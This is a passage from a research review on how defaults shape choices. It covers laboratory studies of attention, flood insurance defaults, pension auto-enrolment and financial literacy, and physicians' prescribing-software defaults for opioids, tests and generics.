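When a default is usually right, people may stop checking it. Caplin and Martin (2012), in *Defaults and Attention*, gave 53 students 36 rounds of a tedious task. Each round had three options, each a sum of 20 numbers written out in words. The students had to find the largest sum, and the computer preselected the first option. The experimenters told them how likely this default was to be the largest, but never whether they had chosen correctly.

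Caplin and Martin counted a decision as inattentive if it took eight seconds or less. They chose this cut-off because students who took longer began to do better than they would have by always accepting the default.

| | Default best 33% of the time | Default best 40% of the time | Default best 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive rounds | 31% | 38% | 49% |
| Kept the default when inattentive | 55% | 83% | 95% |
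| Kept the default when attentive | 37% | 45% | 51% |
| Chose the best option, all rounds | 55% | 55% | 58% |

A better default helped the students who weren't paying attention, but it also led more students not to pay attention. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and none of the differences were statistically significant. In the published version, Caplin and Martin (2017) conclude that this drop in attention can completely offset the benefit of a good default.

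The students' inattention wasn't necessarily irrational, since it saved them time and effort for other things. *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* offers some support for this in a laboratory experiment where people had two tasks. Simpler choices and good defaults improved decisions in the task they targeted and brought substantial benefits beyond it.

Caplin and Martin looked for evidence that good defaults teach people a lasting habit of inattention and did not find it. Students who had a more informative default in the first 12 rounds did no worse in the next 12.

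However, de Haan and Linde (2018), in *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’*, did find a lasting effect. Participants chose among six options in a difficult task. For 25 rounds, the default was the best option for one group and a random option for the other. Both groups then had random defaults. People who had started with good defaults were more likely to follow the random ones, and they made worse choices as a result.

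According to NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), an article from the Norwegian business school where de Haan worked, the first group had accepted the good defaults almost every time. Its members quickly noticed that something had changed, and many stopped accepting the default, but they still did worse than the other group. De Haan attributes this to options becoming more attractive when people have chosen them before. The earlier working paper, *Nudge lullaby* (2011), found that the effect remained after controlling for a rough measure of effort, so laziness is probably not the full explanation.

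The two experiments' results may differ because Caplin and Martin announced the new odds whenever the quality of the default changed, while De Haan and Linde's participants apparently had to work them out themselves. Outside the laboratory, people are probably more often in the position of De Haan and Linde's participants, for example when nearly all of a coding agent's permission prompts are harmless and a dangerous one looks much the same.

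### When practice should strengthen or weaken a default

These results fit together if people learn mainly from what usually happens. Experience can then make people more or less likely to follow the same default, depending on how its benefits and drawbacks are spread over time.

| Results of following the default | Likely effect of practice |
|---|---|
| Better nearly every time | People follow it more, and some continue after it becomes worse |
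| Slightly worse most of the time, but much better on rare occasions | People follow it less, even if it is better on average |
| Slightly better most of the time, but much worse on rare occasions | People follow it more, even if it is worse on average |
| Too delayed or hidden to compare | Little change |

None of these experiments directly tested the prediction in the third row. It follows from swapping the two options in Roth and colleagues' protective condition. If people abandon a safe default because the risky alternative usually pays more, they should keep the risky option when it is the default. The last row applies to choices such as pensions.

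### Homeowners who have bought flood insurance

Researchers can't randomly assign people years of practice, so the evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) compared 599 homeowners in the Netherlands, where few people buy flood insurance, with 588 in the UK, where home insurance normally includes it.

All participants imagined buying a new house with a 1 in 1,250 chance of flooding each year. Flood cover cost €64 a year, or £56 in the UK. The researchers randomly made this cover opt-out or opt-in. The choice was hypothetical.

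Making cover the default raised uptake in the Netherlands by 17 to 18 percentage points, from just over half to about 70%. In the UK, about 83% chose cover under either default, which left less room for an effect. If the default had led the same proportion of otherwise uninsured people to take cover as in the Netherlands, UK uptake would have risen by only about 7 points, close to the smallest effect that a sample of this size could reliably detect. But Robinson and colleagues still found a significant difference between the countries using a statistical model that makes some allowance for high uptake.

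That difference was no longer significant after controlling for whether people had bought flood insurance or been flooded. People with this experience seemed less likely to choose cover when it was the default, although among UK policyholders the result was only marginally significant.

There are two problems with treating the policyholders as practised choosers. Only 39% of the UK participants said they had flood insurance, while the true national figure is about 95%. Many of the others probably had it without knowing, so the question partly measured how well people knew their own policies. The researchers also asked this question after the experiment, and people whose imaginary policy had included flood cover were more likely to say they had it in real life, so the default may have influenced their answers.

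Krieger and Felder's *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?* (2013) is a cleaner test of practice, using a laboratory experiment on health insurance. Robinson and colleagues report that the default increased coverage at first, but its effect faded when participants made the choice repeatedly.

Neglect of rare events does not explain the result among people who had been flooded. They had seen the rare loss happen, so they should have been especially willing to keep the cover. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people with firm views may feel pushed by an opt-out default and resist it, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone felt this way. Only about 50 of the UK participants had been flooded, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain.

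## Do financially literate savers depart from pension defaults?

Financially literate savers seem to follow pension defaults less than other savers do, but the defaults still influence many of them. Financial literacy here means knowledge of interest, inflation and risk, which researchers usually measure with a short quiz.

Pensions are a useful test of knowledge because people see the results of their choices too late for practice to help much.

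### Automatic enrolment

Under automatic enrolment, an employer or government signs workers up for a pension and deducts contributions from their pay unless they opt out. In the best-known American case, which Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described in 2001, 49% of new employees joined their employer's plan when they had to opt in. After the employer switched to automatic enrolment, 86% took part, according to a summary on the economics website VoxEU.

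Many of the 86% had good reason to stay, since American employers often add money to what a worker saves. Staying enrolled therefore does not show that the default influenced them.

### A German default that most people rejected

In 2013 Germany changed the pension default for "mini-jobs", which pay up to a few hundred euros a month. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) uses public pension insurance records to measure what happened.

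Mini-jobbers had an unusually simple choice. Their employers paid 15% of their wages into the public pension whatever they decided, and they could either add a contribution fixed by law, which was 3.9% of wages in 2013, or add nothing. They could not choose between funds. Until the end of 2012, workers had to fill in a one-page form to enrol, but in jobs that started from January 2013 they were enrolled unless they filled in the form to opt out.

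For most of them, enrolling was not obviously a good deal. Someone who earned €450 a month paid about €210 over a year, which added about 93 cents to their monthly pension. At 2013 values, they would have needed nearly 19 years of retirement to get the money back, ignoring interest. The benefit could be much larger for the few people who were just short of a minimum period that German pensions require, such as five years for an ordinary pension or 35 for early retirement, because each month of enrolment counted in full towards it.

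Bucher-Koenen and colleagues compared jobs that started before and after the reform, using 184,696 new mini-jobs held by 92,806 people. Enrolment in the first month averaged 6% before the reform and 29% after it, and they estimate the default effect at 23 percentage points. About 70% of workers opted out immediately. Among people still in their jobs after 12 months, the effect was 16 points. The researchers attribute most of this decline to differences between people who keep mini-jobs longer and those who leave, rather than to late opt-outs.

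They also followed 10,376 people who started mini-jobs under both defaults:

| Behaviour | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never enrolled | 63% |
| Always enrolled | 2% |
| Followed the default every time | 17% |
| Some other pattern | 18% |

Workers responded to what enrolment was worth to them. The default effect was 14 points smaller for the lowest earners, for whom enrolling was more expensive because they had to top up their contribution to a legal minimum. It was 9 points larger for people within a year of a pension threshold. But workers in households with nothing left to save at the end of the month were no more likely to opt out than others, even though locking money away until retirement probably suited them least.

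The default effect was also about 1.3 points smaller for each additional year that people had spent in mini-jobs. Experienced workers were more likely to enrol when they had to opt in and less likely to stay enrolled when they had to opt out, so they left both defaults more often. They had probably seen the form before and knew what it was for, since they can't have learned from how their pensions turned out. People who stay in mini-jobs for years may also differ from newcomers in other ways.

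### Not knowing whether you are enrolled

The study's evidence on knowledge comes from a smaller sample of 821 people whose pension records could be matched with their answers to a household survey. The survey asked mini-jobbers whether they were enrolled. About three-quarters always answered correctly, 13% were enrolled without knowing it, and 12% wrongly thought they were enrolled.

The default effect was 21 points among people who knew their status and 41 points among people who had got it wrong at least once. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference is about 13 to 26 points. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, since the 821 people account for 2,372 jobs and the paper does not mention adjusting for people who appear more than once.

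The measure covers what people know about their own enrollment, so the result doesn't show that financial literacy halves the default effect. In an earlier draft, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2024) called the same measure "financial literacy" and came close to drawing that conclusion. The 2026 version calls it "enrollment knowledge", which is a better name because a person can understand compound interest and still forget what they signed on their first day at work, or learn that they are enrolled from a payslip without ever having heard of compound interest.

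The draft also pointed to larger default effects among women, East Germans and foreign citizens, and suggested that lower literacy or less familiarity with German social insurance might explain them. In the 2026 version, which uses a different sample and excludes people under 25, none of these differences is statistically significant in the fullest analysis.

Attention is a more natural reading of the measure. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues argue that inattention is the main remaining explanation for keeping this default, because the form was short, there were only two options, and the employer had not chosen the default and so could not have meant it as advice. The last reason is the weakest, since the government chose the default and workers could have taken it as the government's advice.

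Following the default could also have caused the mistaken answers. People who opted out had to sign a form, which gave them something to remember, while those who kept the default did nothing and so had less reason to know that they were enrolled. The survey has only included the question since 2018, years after many of these jobs began, and the researchers treat the answers as a fixed trait.

A rough table shows the problem. Suppose that 30 in every 100 people in the survey were enrolled, which is close to the share in new jobs after the reform. The published figures then imply roughly this:

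| | Knew their status | Got it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Not enrolled | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the people who got it wrong, 52% were enrolled, compared with 23% of those who knew. The same table shows that 43% of enrolled people got it wrong, compared with 17% of the others. These figures could reflect confused people keeping the default, or people losing track of a default they had kept.

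Losing track is unlikely to be the full explanation, because nearly half of the people who got it wrong were not enrolled at all. Some of them may have signed the opt-out form without understanding what it was. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test workers' knowledge before they start a job. The German study provides only weak evidence about financial literacy, though its evidence on the size of the default effect is strong.

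### When literacy matters and when procrastination does

Goda, Levy and colleagues measured literacy more directly in *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-In and Auto-Enrollment?* (2019). They surveyed nearly 1,400 employees of the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, and linked the answers to records of their 2017 pension contributions. Employees hired before August 2010 had started with a default contribution of zero, while those hired later were automatically enrolled at 3% of salary.

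The survey also measured present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present. Aaron Sojourner, one of the researchers, describes it as "sincere, well-intentioned procrastination" (quoted in Clement, 2020, *Saving for retirement*). People with strong present bias plan to start saving tomorrow, but the next day they postpone it again.

Under opt-in, literacy predicted what people did and present bias did not. Under automatic enrolment it was the other way round. The table shows the differences associated with one standard deviation more of each trait, after controlling for salary, education and demographics:

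| | Opt-in: more literacy | Automatic enrolment: more present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing at the default rate | 2.7 points less likely (30%) | 4.5 points more likely (30%) |
| Annual contribution | $684 more (8%) | $369 less (7%) |
| Contributing the legal maximum | 2.5 points more likely (19%) | 1.2 points less likely (9%) |

(The VoxEU summary, which gives these figures, words two of the literacy results in the opposite direction. The directions here follow Clement's account, which also agrees with the summary's own conclusion.)

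These percentages imply that most people had left both defaults by 2017, when only about 9% of the opt-in group were still at zero and about 15% of the other group were at 3%. The opt-in group had been employed for more than six years, so the results describe long-term employees and may not apply to someone's first months in a job.

Goda and colleagues explain the pattern by weighing the drawbacks of leaving the default against the benefits. In an invented example, the paperwork feels like a loss of 100 today, and people with present bias count future gains at half their value.

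- When the default is zero, a literate saver expects to gain 1,000 by joining. Even at half value this is well above 100, so literate procrastinators join. A less literate saver expects to gain only 80, and stays out even without any present bias.
- When the default is 3%, suppose both savers expect to gain 150 by moving to the rate they prefer. Without present bias, they switch. With it, the gain feels like 75, so they stay at 3%, whether or not they are literate.

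The less literate saver in this example may want to leave the 3% default to save less. If literate people tend to switch to higher rates and others to lower ones, literacy could affect how much people save without affecting how many keep the default.

Financial literacy predicted leaving the default only where the default was to save nothing, which is the default that financial knowledge gives people the clearest reason to reject. If literacy helped people resist defaults in general, it should have predicted leaving under both systems.

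Even if literate and less literate employees kept the 3% default at similar rates under automatic enrolment, it may have affected their saving differently. Literate employees saved more under opt-in, but Goda and colleagues found no significant difference by literacy under automatic enrolment. If employees under the two systems were otherwise alike, automatic enrolment must have raised saving mainly among the less literate, since literate employees would have been saving without it. The researchers draw the same conclusion, provided their estimates are causal.

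That condition is quite uncertain because Goda and colleagues did not randomise the default, and the two groups started work in different years. A non-significant result may also reflect a real association too small for the sample to detect. The same applies to present bias under opt-in, so the difference between the two systems may be smaller than it looks.

People are also much more likely to leave a default that is far from what they want. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied a plan whose default was much higher than usual. Only 25% of employees were still at the default a year after being hired, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Greater financial literacy seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, and a 12% deduction gives almost anyone a reason to look at the form.

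### Pre-filled answers in an online form

Two Dutch experiments randomised the default, which removes the problem of comparing different groups of employees. Their weakness is that the choices were hypothetical.

Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef (2020), in *Keuzes tijdens de pensioenopbouw* ("Choices while building up a pension"), asked 1,583 employees whether they would like to suspend their pension contributions, or pay extra, for one, three or five years. The screen showed each person how this would affect their own income and pension. Half of the participants were asked about suspending first, and the other half about paying extra first. On whichever question came first, the researchers left the answer blank for half of the participants, pre-filled a three-year change for a quarter, and pre-filled "no change" for the rest.

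When no answer was pre-filled, 59% of participants chose "no change". Pre-filling "no change" raised that share by 6 to 13 points, depending on which question came first. Pre-filling a three-year change had a larger effect, about 22 points. The share who chose to suspend their contributions for three years rose from 4% to 26%, and the share who chose to pay extra for three years rose from 10% to a little over 30%. Procrastination cannot explain these effects, because participants had to look at the question anyway and could change the answer with one click.

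People were also 10 points more likely to choose a change, such as paying extra, when the question about it came first. The experiment's English summary, *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions*, reports that question order influenced financially literate people less. The Dutch summary describes them as people who have less trouble with financial matters, which could reflect their own rating rather than a quiz score. Neither summary gives the size of the difference.

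This finding is easy to overstate, because order is not a default. Nothing happens to a person who reads the first question and does not answer it. Neither summary reports that literate people were less influenced by the pre-filled answers. They do report that people were no more likely to leave a default that seemed to suit them badly than one that seemed to suit them well. The German workers who had no money to spare behaved similarly.

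### Taking the advice out of a default

The other experiment, *Default as advice?* (2021), published by the Dutch financial regulator AFM, tested why preselected answers work. In it, 1,076 people said whether they wanted their pension fund to invest more sustainably and whether they wanted it to protect itself more against changes in interest rates. For each question, they could keep the current policy or change it.

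Each person answered one question with nothing selected and one with "keep" or "change" already selected. Half of them also read that the computer had picked the preselected answer at random. This was meant to stop them from taking the preselected answer as advice, without changing the effort of switching.

| | Chose change when "change" was preselected | Chose change when "keep" was preselected | Default effect |
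|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preselection | 70% | 24% | 46 points |
| Described as random | 64% | 28% | 36 points |

When no answer was preselected, 47% chose change. More than three-quarters of the default effect remained after the researchers removed the implied advice. The reduction was not statistically significant for either preselected answer. Combining the results for both answers gives a reduction of about 10 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 22, so implied advice could account for anywhere from none to nearly half of the effect.

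The remaining effect must have come from effort, endowment or something similar. Switching took a single click, so the effort was mostly in thinking about the question. Some participants may also have ignored or disbelieved the sentence about random selection.

The effects were nearly the same, at 48 points for the sustainability question and 45 for interest rates, although the researchers had expected a smaller effect on sustainability because they thought people would have firmer views about it. The researchers did not measure how firm anyone's views were, so the result is weak evidence on whether firm views protected the environmental economists in Gothenburg.

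#### Results by literacy

Participants also took a three-question quiz on inflation, compound interest and the risk of shares. About 10% got every question wrong and 28% got every question right. With an ordinary preselection, the default effect was 67 percentage points among the lowest scorers (81% chose change under one default and 14% under the other) and 41 points among the highest scorers (65% and 24%).

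A difference of 26 points is large, but the estimate is very imprecise. Only about 100 people got every question wrong, and they were split among four versions of the experiment, with roughly 25 in each. On a rough calculation, the interval for the difference runs from about zero to about 50 points.

The researchers' own analysis looks at each preselected answer separately. It gives the number of points by which each one moved choices, compared with having nothing selected:

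| Preselected answer | No correct answers | Three correct answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Change" | 38 | 16 | 22 (0 to 44) |
| "Change", described as random | 36 | 9 | 27 (4 to 51) |
| "Keep" | 25 | 24 | 1 (−22 to 24) |
| "Keep", described as random | 23 | 14 | 9 (−18 to 36) |

Financially literate people resisted a preselected change more than others did, and the difference was barely statistically significant. They resisted a preselected "keep" no more than others did, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a 20-point difference there too. The comparison also leaves out the 62% of participants who got one or two questions right.

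Removing the advice seems to have mattered least to the least literate people. With the two directions added together, the default effect fell by 4 points among the lowest scorers, from 63 to 59, and by 17 points among the highest scorers, from 40 to 23. This is puzzling if less literate people follow defaults because they take them as advice, since removing the advice should then matter most to them. Perhaps people who struggled with the quiz also paid less attention to the extra sentence, or perhaps they kept the selected answer because they had no idea what to put instead. With so few low scorers, the difference could easily be chance.

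### Why literate savers still follow defaults

Taken at face value, the Dutch quiz results mean that high literacy reduces the default effect by about two-fifths. If knowing one's enrolment status counted as literacy, the German results would mean a reduction of about half. Neither study suggests that the effect disappears. The default moved even the Dutch participants who got every question right by 41 points, more than the average default effect in the 2019 meta-analysis.

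They also moved much more than the financially literate people in Mrkva and colleagues' consumer studies, whose choices changed by only a few points. The most likely reason is that people could use financial knowledge to answer the questions in those studies. Someone who understands interest can work out which debt to repay first. But that knowledge is not enough to decide how much interest-rate risk a pension fund should take, or whether it should invest more sustainably, so a person with a perfect quiz score may have been nearly as unsure about those questions as everyone else.

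The American results support the same conclusion. Financial literacy predicted leaving a default of zero, where basic financial knowledge gives a fairly clear answer. It did not detectably predict leaving a default of 3%, where the best alternative depends on a person's age, debts and plans. So financial literacy probably shrinks default effects mainly when people can use it to work out what to choose instead.

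A perfect score on three questions is also a low standard for expertise, and more than a quarter of the Dutch participants met it. An actuary or a pension fund manager might resist defaults much better, particularly on a subject such as interest-rate risk, where their training gives them their own opinion.

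## Do physicians follow the defaults in their prescribing software?

Physicians sometimes follow the defaults in their prescribing software. When a hospital changes the number of tablets its software fills in, the average prescription usually changes by less than a third of that amount. Defaults have much larger effects on some routine choices, such as whether to order a blood test. These studies show that expertise doesn't remove default effects, but they can't show whether it weakens them, because they compare physicians only with one another and not with laypeople.

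Physicians are still a harder test of default effects than savers with a perfect score on a three-question quiz. They have years of training in the subject of the choice, many make the same choice every week, and a bad choice can hurt a patient.

### How a default enters a medical order

American physicians mostly order drugs and tests through an electronic health record, software that holds patients' notes and sends orders to the pharmacy or laboratory. Its simplest default is a pre-filled number. For example, when a physician picks a painkiller for a patient with a broken wrist, the quantity is already set to 20 tablets. The patient gets 20 unless she changes the number.

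Order sets contain another kind of default. An order set is a prepared list of tests or treatments for a common situation, such as admitting a child with pneumonia. If the hospital ticks some of the boxes in advance, the child gets those tests or treatments unless the physician unticks them.

The software can also substitute one product for another. When a physician types the brand name of a drug, the pharmacy receives an order for the generic equivalent unless she ticks a box marked "dispense as written".

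### How far tablet counts follow the default

Most of the research concerns opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. Patients often have tablets left over, which other people may misuse, so many American hospitals have lowered the default number of tablets in their prescribing software.

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, in two emergency departments in San Francisco and Oakland. According to the trial's registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*, they compared each hospital's usual default with four new settings (5, 10 or 15 tablets, or a blank field that the prescriber had to fill in). They changed the settings at random over five four-week blocks without telling the prescribers about the changes or the study. The 104 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote 4,320 prescriptions. For each tablet added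 to the default, they prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), according to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020).

A slope of 1 would mean that prescribers always took the default, and a slope of 0 that they ignored it. A slope of 0.19 means that raising the default by 10 tablets raises the average prescription by about 2. Prescribers could all be moving a fifth of the way towards the default, or they could be accepting it exactly for one prescription in five and ignoring it for the rest.

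Other studies suggest that defaults affect prescribing at least partly because physicians copy them. *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*, a pilot study in two health systems, introduced a default of 15 pills. The share of prescriptions for exactly 15 pills rose from 16% to 37% in one system and from 4% to 7% in the other, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

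The slope in Montoy's experiment may also be too high. It fell to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) when the researchers adjusted for other factors, which would mean less than one extra tablet when the default rises by 10. One possible reason is that the hospitals had different usual defaults, 20 tablets in San Francisco and 12 in Oakland (George 2020, *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*). Comparisons involving either number therefore partly compare two hospitals with different patients and habits.

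Prescription size also did not rise steadily with the default. Prescribers wrote 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of either 10 or 15. In one comparison, the lower default was associated with larger prescriptions.

#### Larger cuts, and what would have happened anyway

In a study of surgical patients at three hospitals, Alexander Chiu and colleagues found that after the default prescription fell from 30 tablets to 12, the median prescription fell from 30 to 20, still above the new default. *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, 2021) gives the average reduction as 5.2 tablets.

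A study like this can't separate the default's effect from that of everything else that changed over the same period, and American physicians were already prescribing fewer opioids. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* by randomising whole clinics in the Bronx. They set a default of 10 tablets at 18 sites and kept the existing default, typically 30 or blank, at 18 others. The study covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

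| Share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | 15.8 points |
| Other sites | 28.4% | 36.0% | 7.6 points |

Nearly half of the rise at the sites with the new default would probably have happened without it. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimate the effect at 7.6 points (6.1 to 9.2), coincidentally the same as the change at the other sites. The average prescription fell by 2.1 tablets.

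Two other studies measured smaller cuts, without a control group. Johnson, Lu and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, studied a reduction from 20 to 12 that the hospital announced in advance. Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* reports on seven hospitals that went from 12 to 8. Dividing the change in the average prescription by the change in the default puts all five studies on roughly the same scale:

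| | Change in default | Change in average prescription | Tablets per tablet of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montoy and colleagues | Varied at random | | 0.19, or 0.08 adjusted |
| Chiu and colleagues | 30 to 12 | −5.2 | 0.29 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 to 12 | −2.0 | 0.25 |
| Consultant360 | 12 to 8 | −0.7 | 0.18 |
| Bachhuber and colleagues | Typically 30 or blank, to 10 | −2.1 | About 0.1 |

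(The Bronx figure treats the old default as 30. The seven-hospital figure converts all opioids into 5 mg oxycodone pills.)

After adjustment for other differences, the two randomised studies give the lowest figures, around 0.1. The before-and-after studies give figures two or three times as high, probably in part because they include a decline that was already under way as part of the default's effect.

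#### Defaults that changed little

Some changes to defaults had hardly any effect. Slovis studied a hospital system that set the default for all opioid tablets to 10 and also required physicians to enter the length of treatment. Outside the emergency department, the median prescription fell only from 54 tablets to 42. For morphine and hydromorphone, two of the stronger drugs, it stayed at 60. A default of 10 is of little use to a physician who wants to prescribe 60, much as most employees chose another rate when the default pension contribution was 12%.

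Removing a default can also fail to reduce prescribing. Michael Zwank and colleagues removed a pre-filled tablet count in an emergency department, expecting smaller prescriptions, but the average rose slightly from 15.3 tablets. If the old default had been close to what physicians would have chosen anyway, removing it gave them no reason to prescribe less.

Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, studied a default of 12 pills, a three-day supply based on a national guideline. At an academic practice, the share of new prescriptions for 12 pills or fewer rose from 12% to 31%. After allowing for the existing trend, they estimated that the default immediately raised the share by 11 percentage points. At a community health centre, where the share was already 44%, the estimated increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

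The default may have worked about equally well at the health centre and the academic practice. The interval for the health centre's estimate runs from −2 to 17 points, which includes the academic practice's 11 points. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the health centre had little room to improve, but more than half of its prescriptions were still for more than 12 pills.

The same study shows that physicians readily override a default when they want something else. Keeping the recommended quantity took 9 keystrokes and changing it took 24, yet about 69% of new prescriptions at the academic practice were for more than 12 pills.

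### Ticked tests and generic drugs

A prescription needs a tablet count, so a physician who deletes the default must think of another number. A test is easier to leave out because the physician doesn't have to think of it at all. This may be why defaults affect tests more than tablet counts.

Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013), in *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, asked 72 clinicians at a children's hospital to write admission orders for six fictitious patients. The software ticked no laboratory tests in advance for two patients, every test for two others, and only the tests that paediatric experts recommended for the remaining two. Every clinician used all three versions, so differences between clinicians can't explain the results.

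When every test was ticked by default, the clinicians ordered significantly more tests and added over $70 to the cost of an admission. When only the recommended tests were ticked, they ordered more of those than when they started from an empty list, but no more tests in total. The recommended tests therefore seem to have replaced others that the clinicians would have chosen themselves.

The effect can be larger in a working hospital. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a hospital that wanted physicians to check patients' platelet counts after a transfusion. Physicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the hospital made it a default and for 59.4% afterwards. When the hospital reversed the change, the share fell to 7.5%.

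That is a default effect of about 52 percentage points, and the reversal makes a background trend an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that the default hadn't taught physicians that the test was worthwhile, since some should then have kept ordering it. More likely, they had no strong view about the test or forgot it when the software stopped including it.

#### Two ways to make generics the default

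Two changes at the University of Pennsylvania had very different effects on generic prescribing. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) evaluated the first, which made general internists' software initially show only generics when they searched for a drug. They had to open another tab to see brand names. Across three classes of drug, the internists' generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points (2.2 to 8.7) relative to that of family physicians, whose software stayed the same. The relative rise was 10.5 points for beta blockers, 4.0 for statins, and a non-significant 2.1 for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

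The second change, in November 2014, added the "dispense as written" box throughout the health system. Generic prescribing immediately rose from 75% to 98%, according to Medical Xpress' *Changing default prescription settings in EMRs increased rates of generic drugs* (2016).

Both changes favoured generics and let physicians opt out. Under the first design, a physician who knew a drug by its brand name could find the brand on the other tab and order it. Under the second, as *Generic medication prescription rates after health system wide redesign of default options* explains, the pharmacy received an order for the generic unless she ticked the opt-out box.

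The default changed the outcome for nearly a quarter of prescriptions, but many physicians probably typed the familiar name and did not mind which version the patient received. The 98% therefore doesn't show that physicians gave up a considered preference for brand-name drugs, and the default may have changed hardly any physician's opinion.

### Senior physicians, trainees and other prescribers

If expertise protects people from defaults, attending physicians, who are fully qualified, should follow them less than residents, who are still training as specialists. One attending surgeon expressed this view in *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2023). Asked whether defaults indicate how much to prescribe, the surgeon said that they can, "although not for me", and that busy residents rely heavily on order sets.

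The best direct comparison gives this only weak support. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, studied an emergency department in Memphis that removed a default of 20 tablets, so that prescribers had to enter a number themselves. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. The table gives the change for each group, with 95% confidence intervals:

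| | Emergency medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | −4.9 (−6.5 to −3.2) | −5.3 (−7.4 to −3.3) |
| Residents | −5.1 (−7.0 to −3.2) | −0.3 (−1.9 to 1.3) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.3 (−8.0 to −4.5) | −0.2 (−1.9 to 1.6) |

In emergency medicine, attendings and residents changed by almost the same amount. In surgery, the attendings changed and the residents did not.

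The surgical result is hard to interpret because an unchanged prescription has two opposite explanations. The residents may have ignored the default and written 20 because their patients needed 20, or they may have learned from the default that 20 was the normal number and kept writing it from memory. Lord and colleagues favour the second explanation because surgical attendings treated similar patients and did cut their prescriptions. De Haan and Linde found a similar lasting effect in the laboratory. But the Memphis study did not measure injuries or pain, and it had no control group.

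Other studies add little. The first Pennsylvania study found similar results among attendings alone, but its estimates for residents were too imprecise to compare. Bachhuber and colleagues, whose typical prescriber had about 11 years in practice, adjusted their estimates for time since medical school but did not report whether the effect differed between junior and senior prescribers. That comparison would have been useful because their study was large and randomised.

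#### Physicians and other clinicians

Johnson and colleagues compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can also prescribe but have shorter training. When the default fell from 20 to 12, physicians changed the least:

| Average tablets per prescription | Default of 20 | Default of 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 12.2 | 11.0 | −1.2 |
| Nurse practitioners | 16.5 | 14.2 | −2.3 |
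| Physician assistants | 14.8 | 12.0 | −2.8 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant and consistent with more training weakening the default's effect. However, the physicians were already prescribing close to 12 tablets when the default was 20, so most of them had less reason to change. They may have prescribed so few because they ignored the old default, or because their patients had different injuries. A few nurse practitioners who prescribed far more than the default also kept that group's average high.

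The Memphis results for emergency medicine are in the same direction, but the intervals overlap, and in surgery the pattern is reversed. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a systematic review of primary care, concludes that it is still unclear whether different members of a care team respond differently to nudges.

Speciality seems to matter less than one might expect. Ancker and colleagues estimated an effect of 11.5 points among medical prescribers and 11.7 among surgical prescribers. In the Bronx, Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant difference between primary care and emergency departments.

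#### Prescribing often

Only the pilot study with the 15-pill default compared frequent prescribers, who have had more practice, with infrequent ones. Prescriptions for exactly 15 pills became more common among frequent prescribers in both health systems, but among infrequent prescribers in only one. The result in the other system is weak evidence against the idea that practice protects people from defaults, because the overall change there was not statistically significant.

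Physicians might learn little from practice about how many tablets to prescribe, because they hear more about prescribing too few than too many. Patients phone for more when they run out, but put leftover tablets in a drawer. One resident told Chua and colleagues of preferring to avoid refill requests, partly because patients wait so long to get through.

A low tablet count is a protective default because it guards against rare addiction or overdose but sometimes causes a small inconvenience. If physicians learned mainly from refill requests, they should gradually abandon it, as the participants in Roth and colleagues' experiment abandoned theirs. But in the Bronx, the effect on the share of small prescriptions was 2.0 points larger between 6 and 18 months after the change than in the first 6 months. Perhaps the physicians had seen few results that would discourage them, since reorders had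 not risen significantly overall.

### Why there is no comparison with laypeople

Laypeople can't prescribe opioids, so these hospital studies couldn't compare them with physicians. A slope of 0.1 or 0.2 looks like fairly strong resistance to the default, but nobody knows what the slope would be for people without medical training filling in the same form.

Comparing these results with the 27-point average from the 2019 meta-analysis doesn't show whether physicians are more or less susceptible to defaults than average. Much of the evidence on physicians is measured in tablets, which have no fixed conversion into percentage points. The effects that were reported in percentage points vary widely, for example from about 5 points for the first change to generic prescribing in Pennsylvania to 52 for platelet counts, so the answer depends on which study one chooses.

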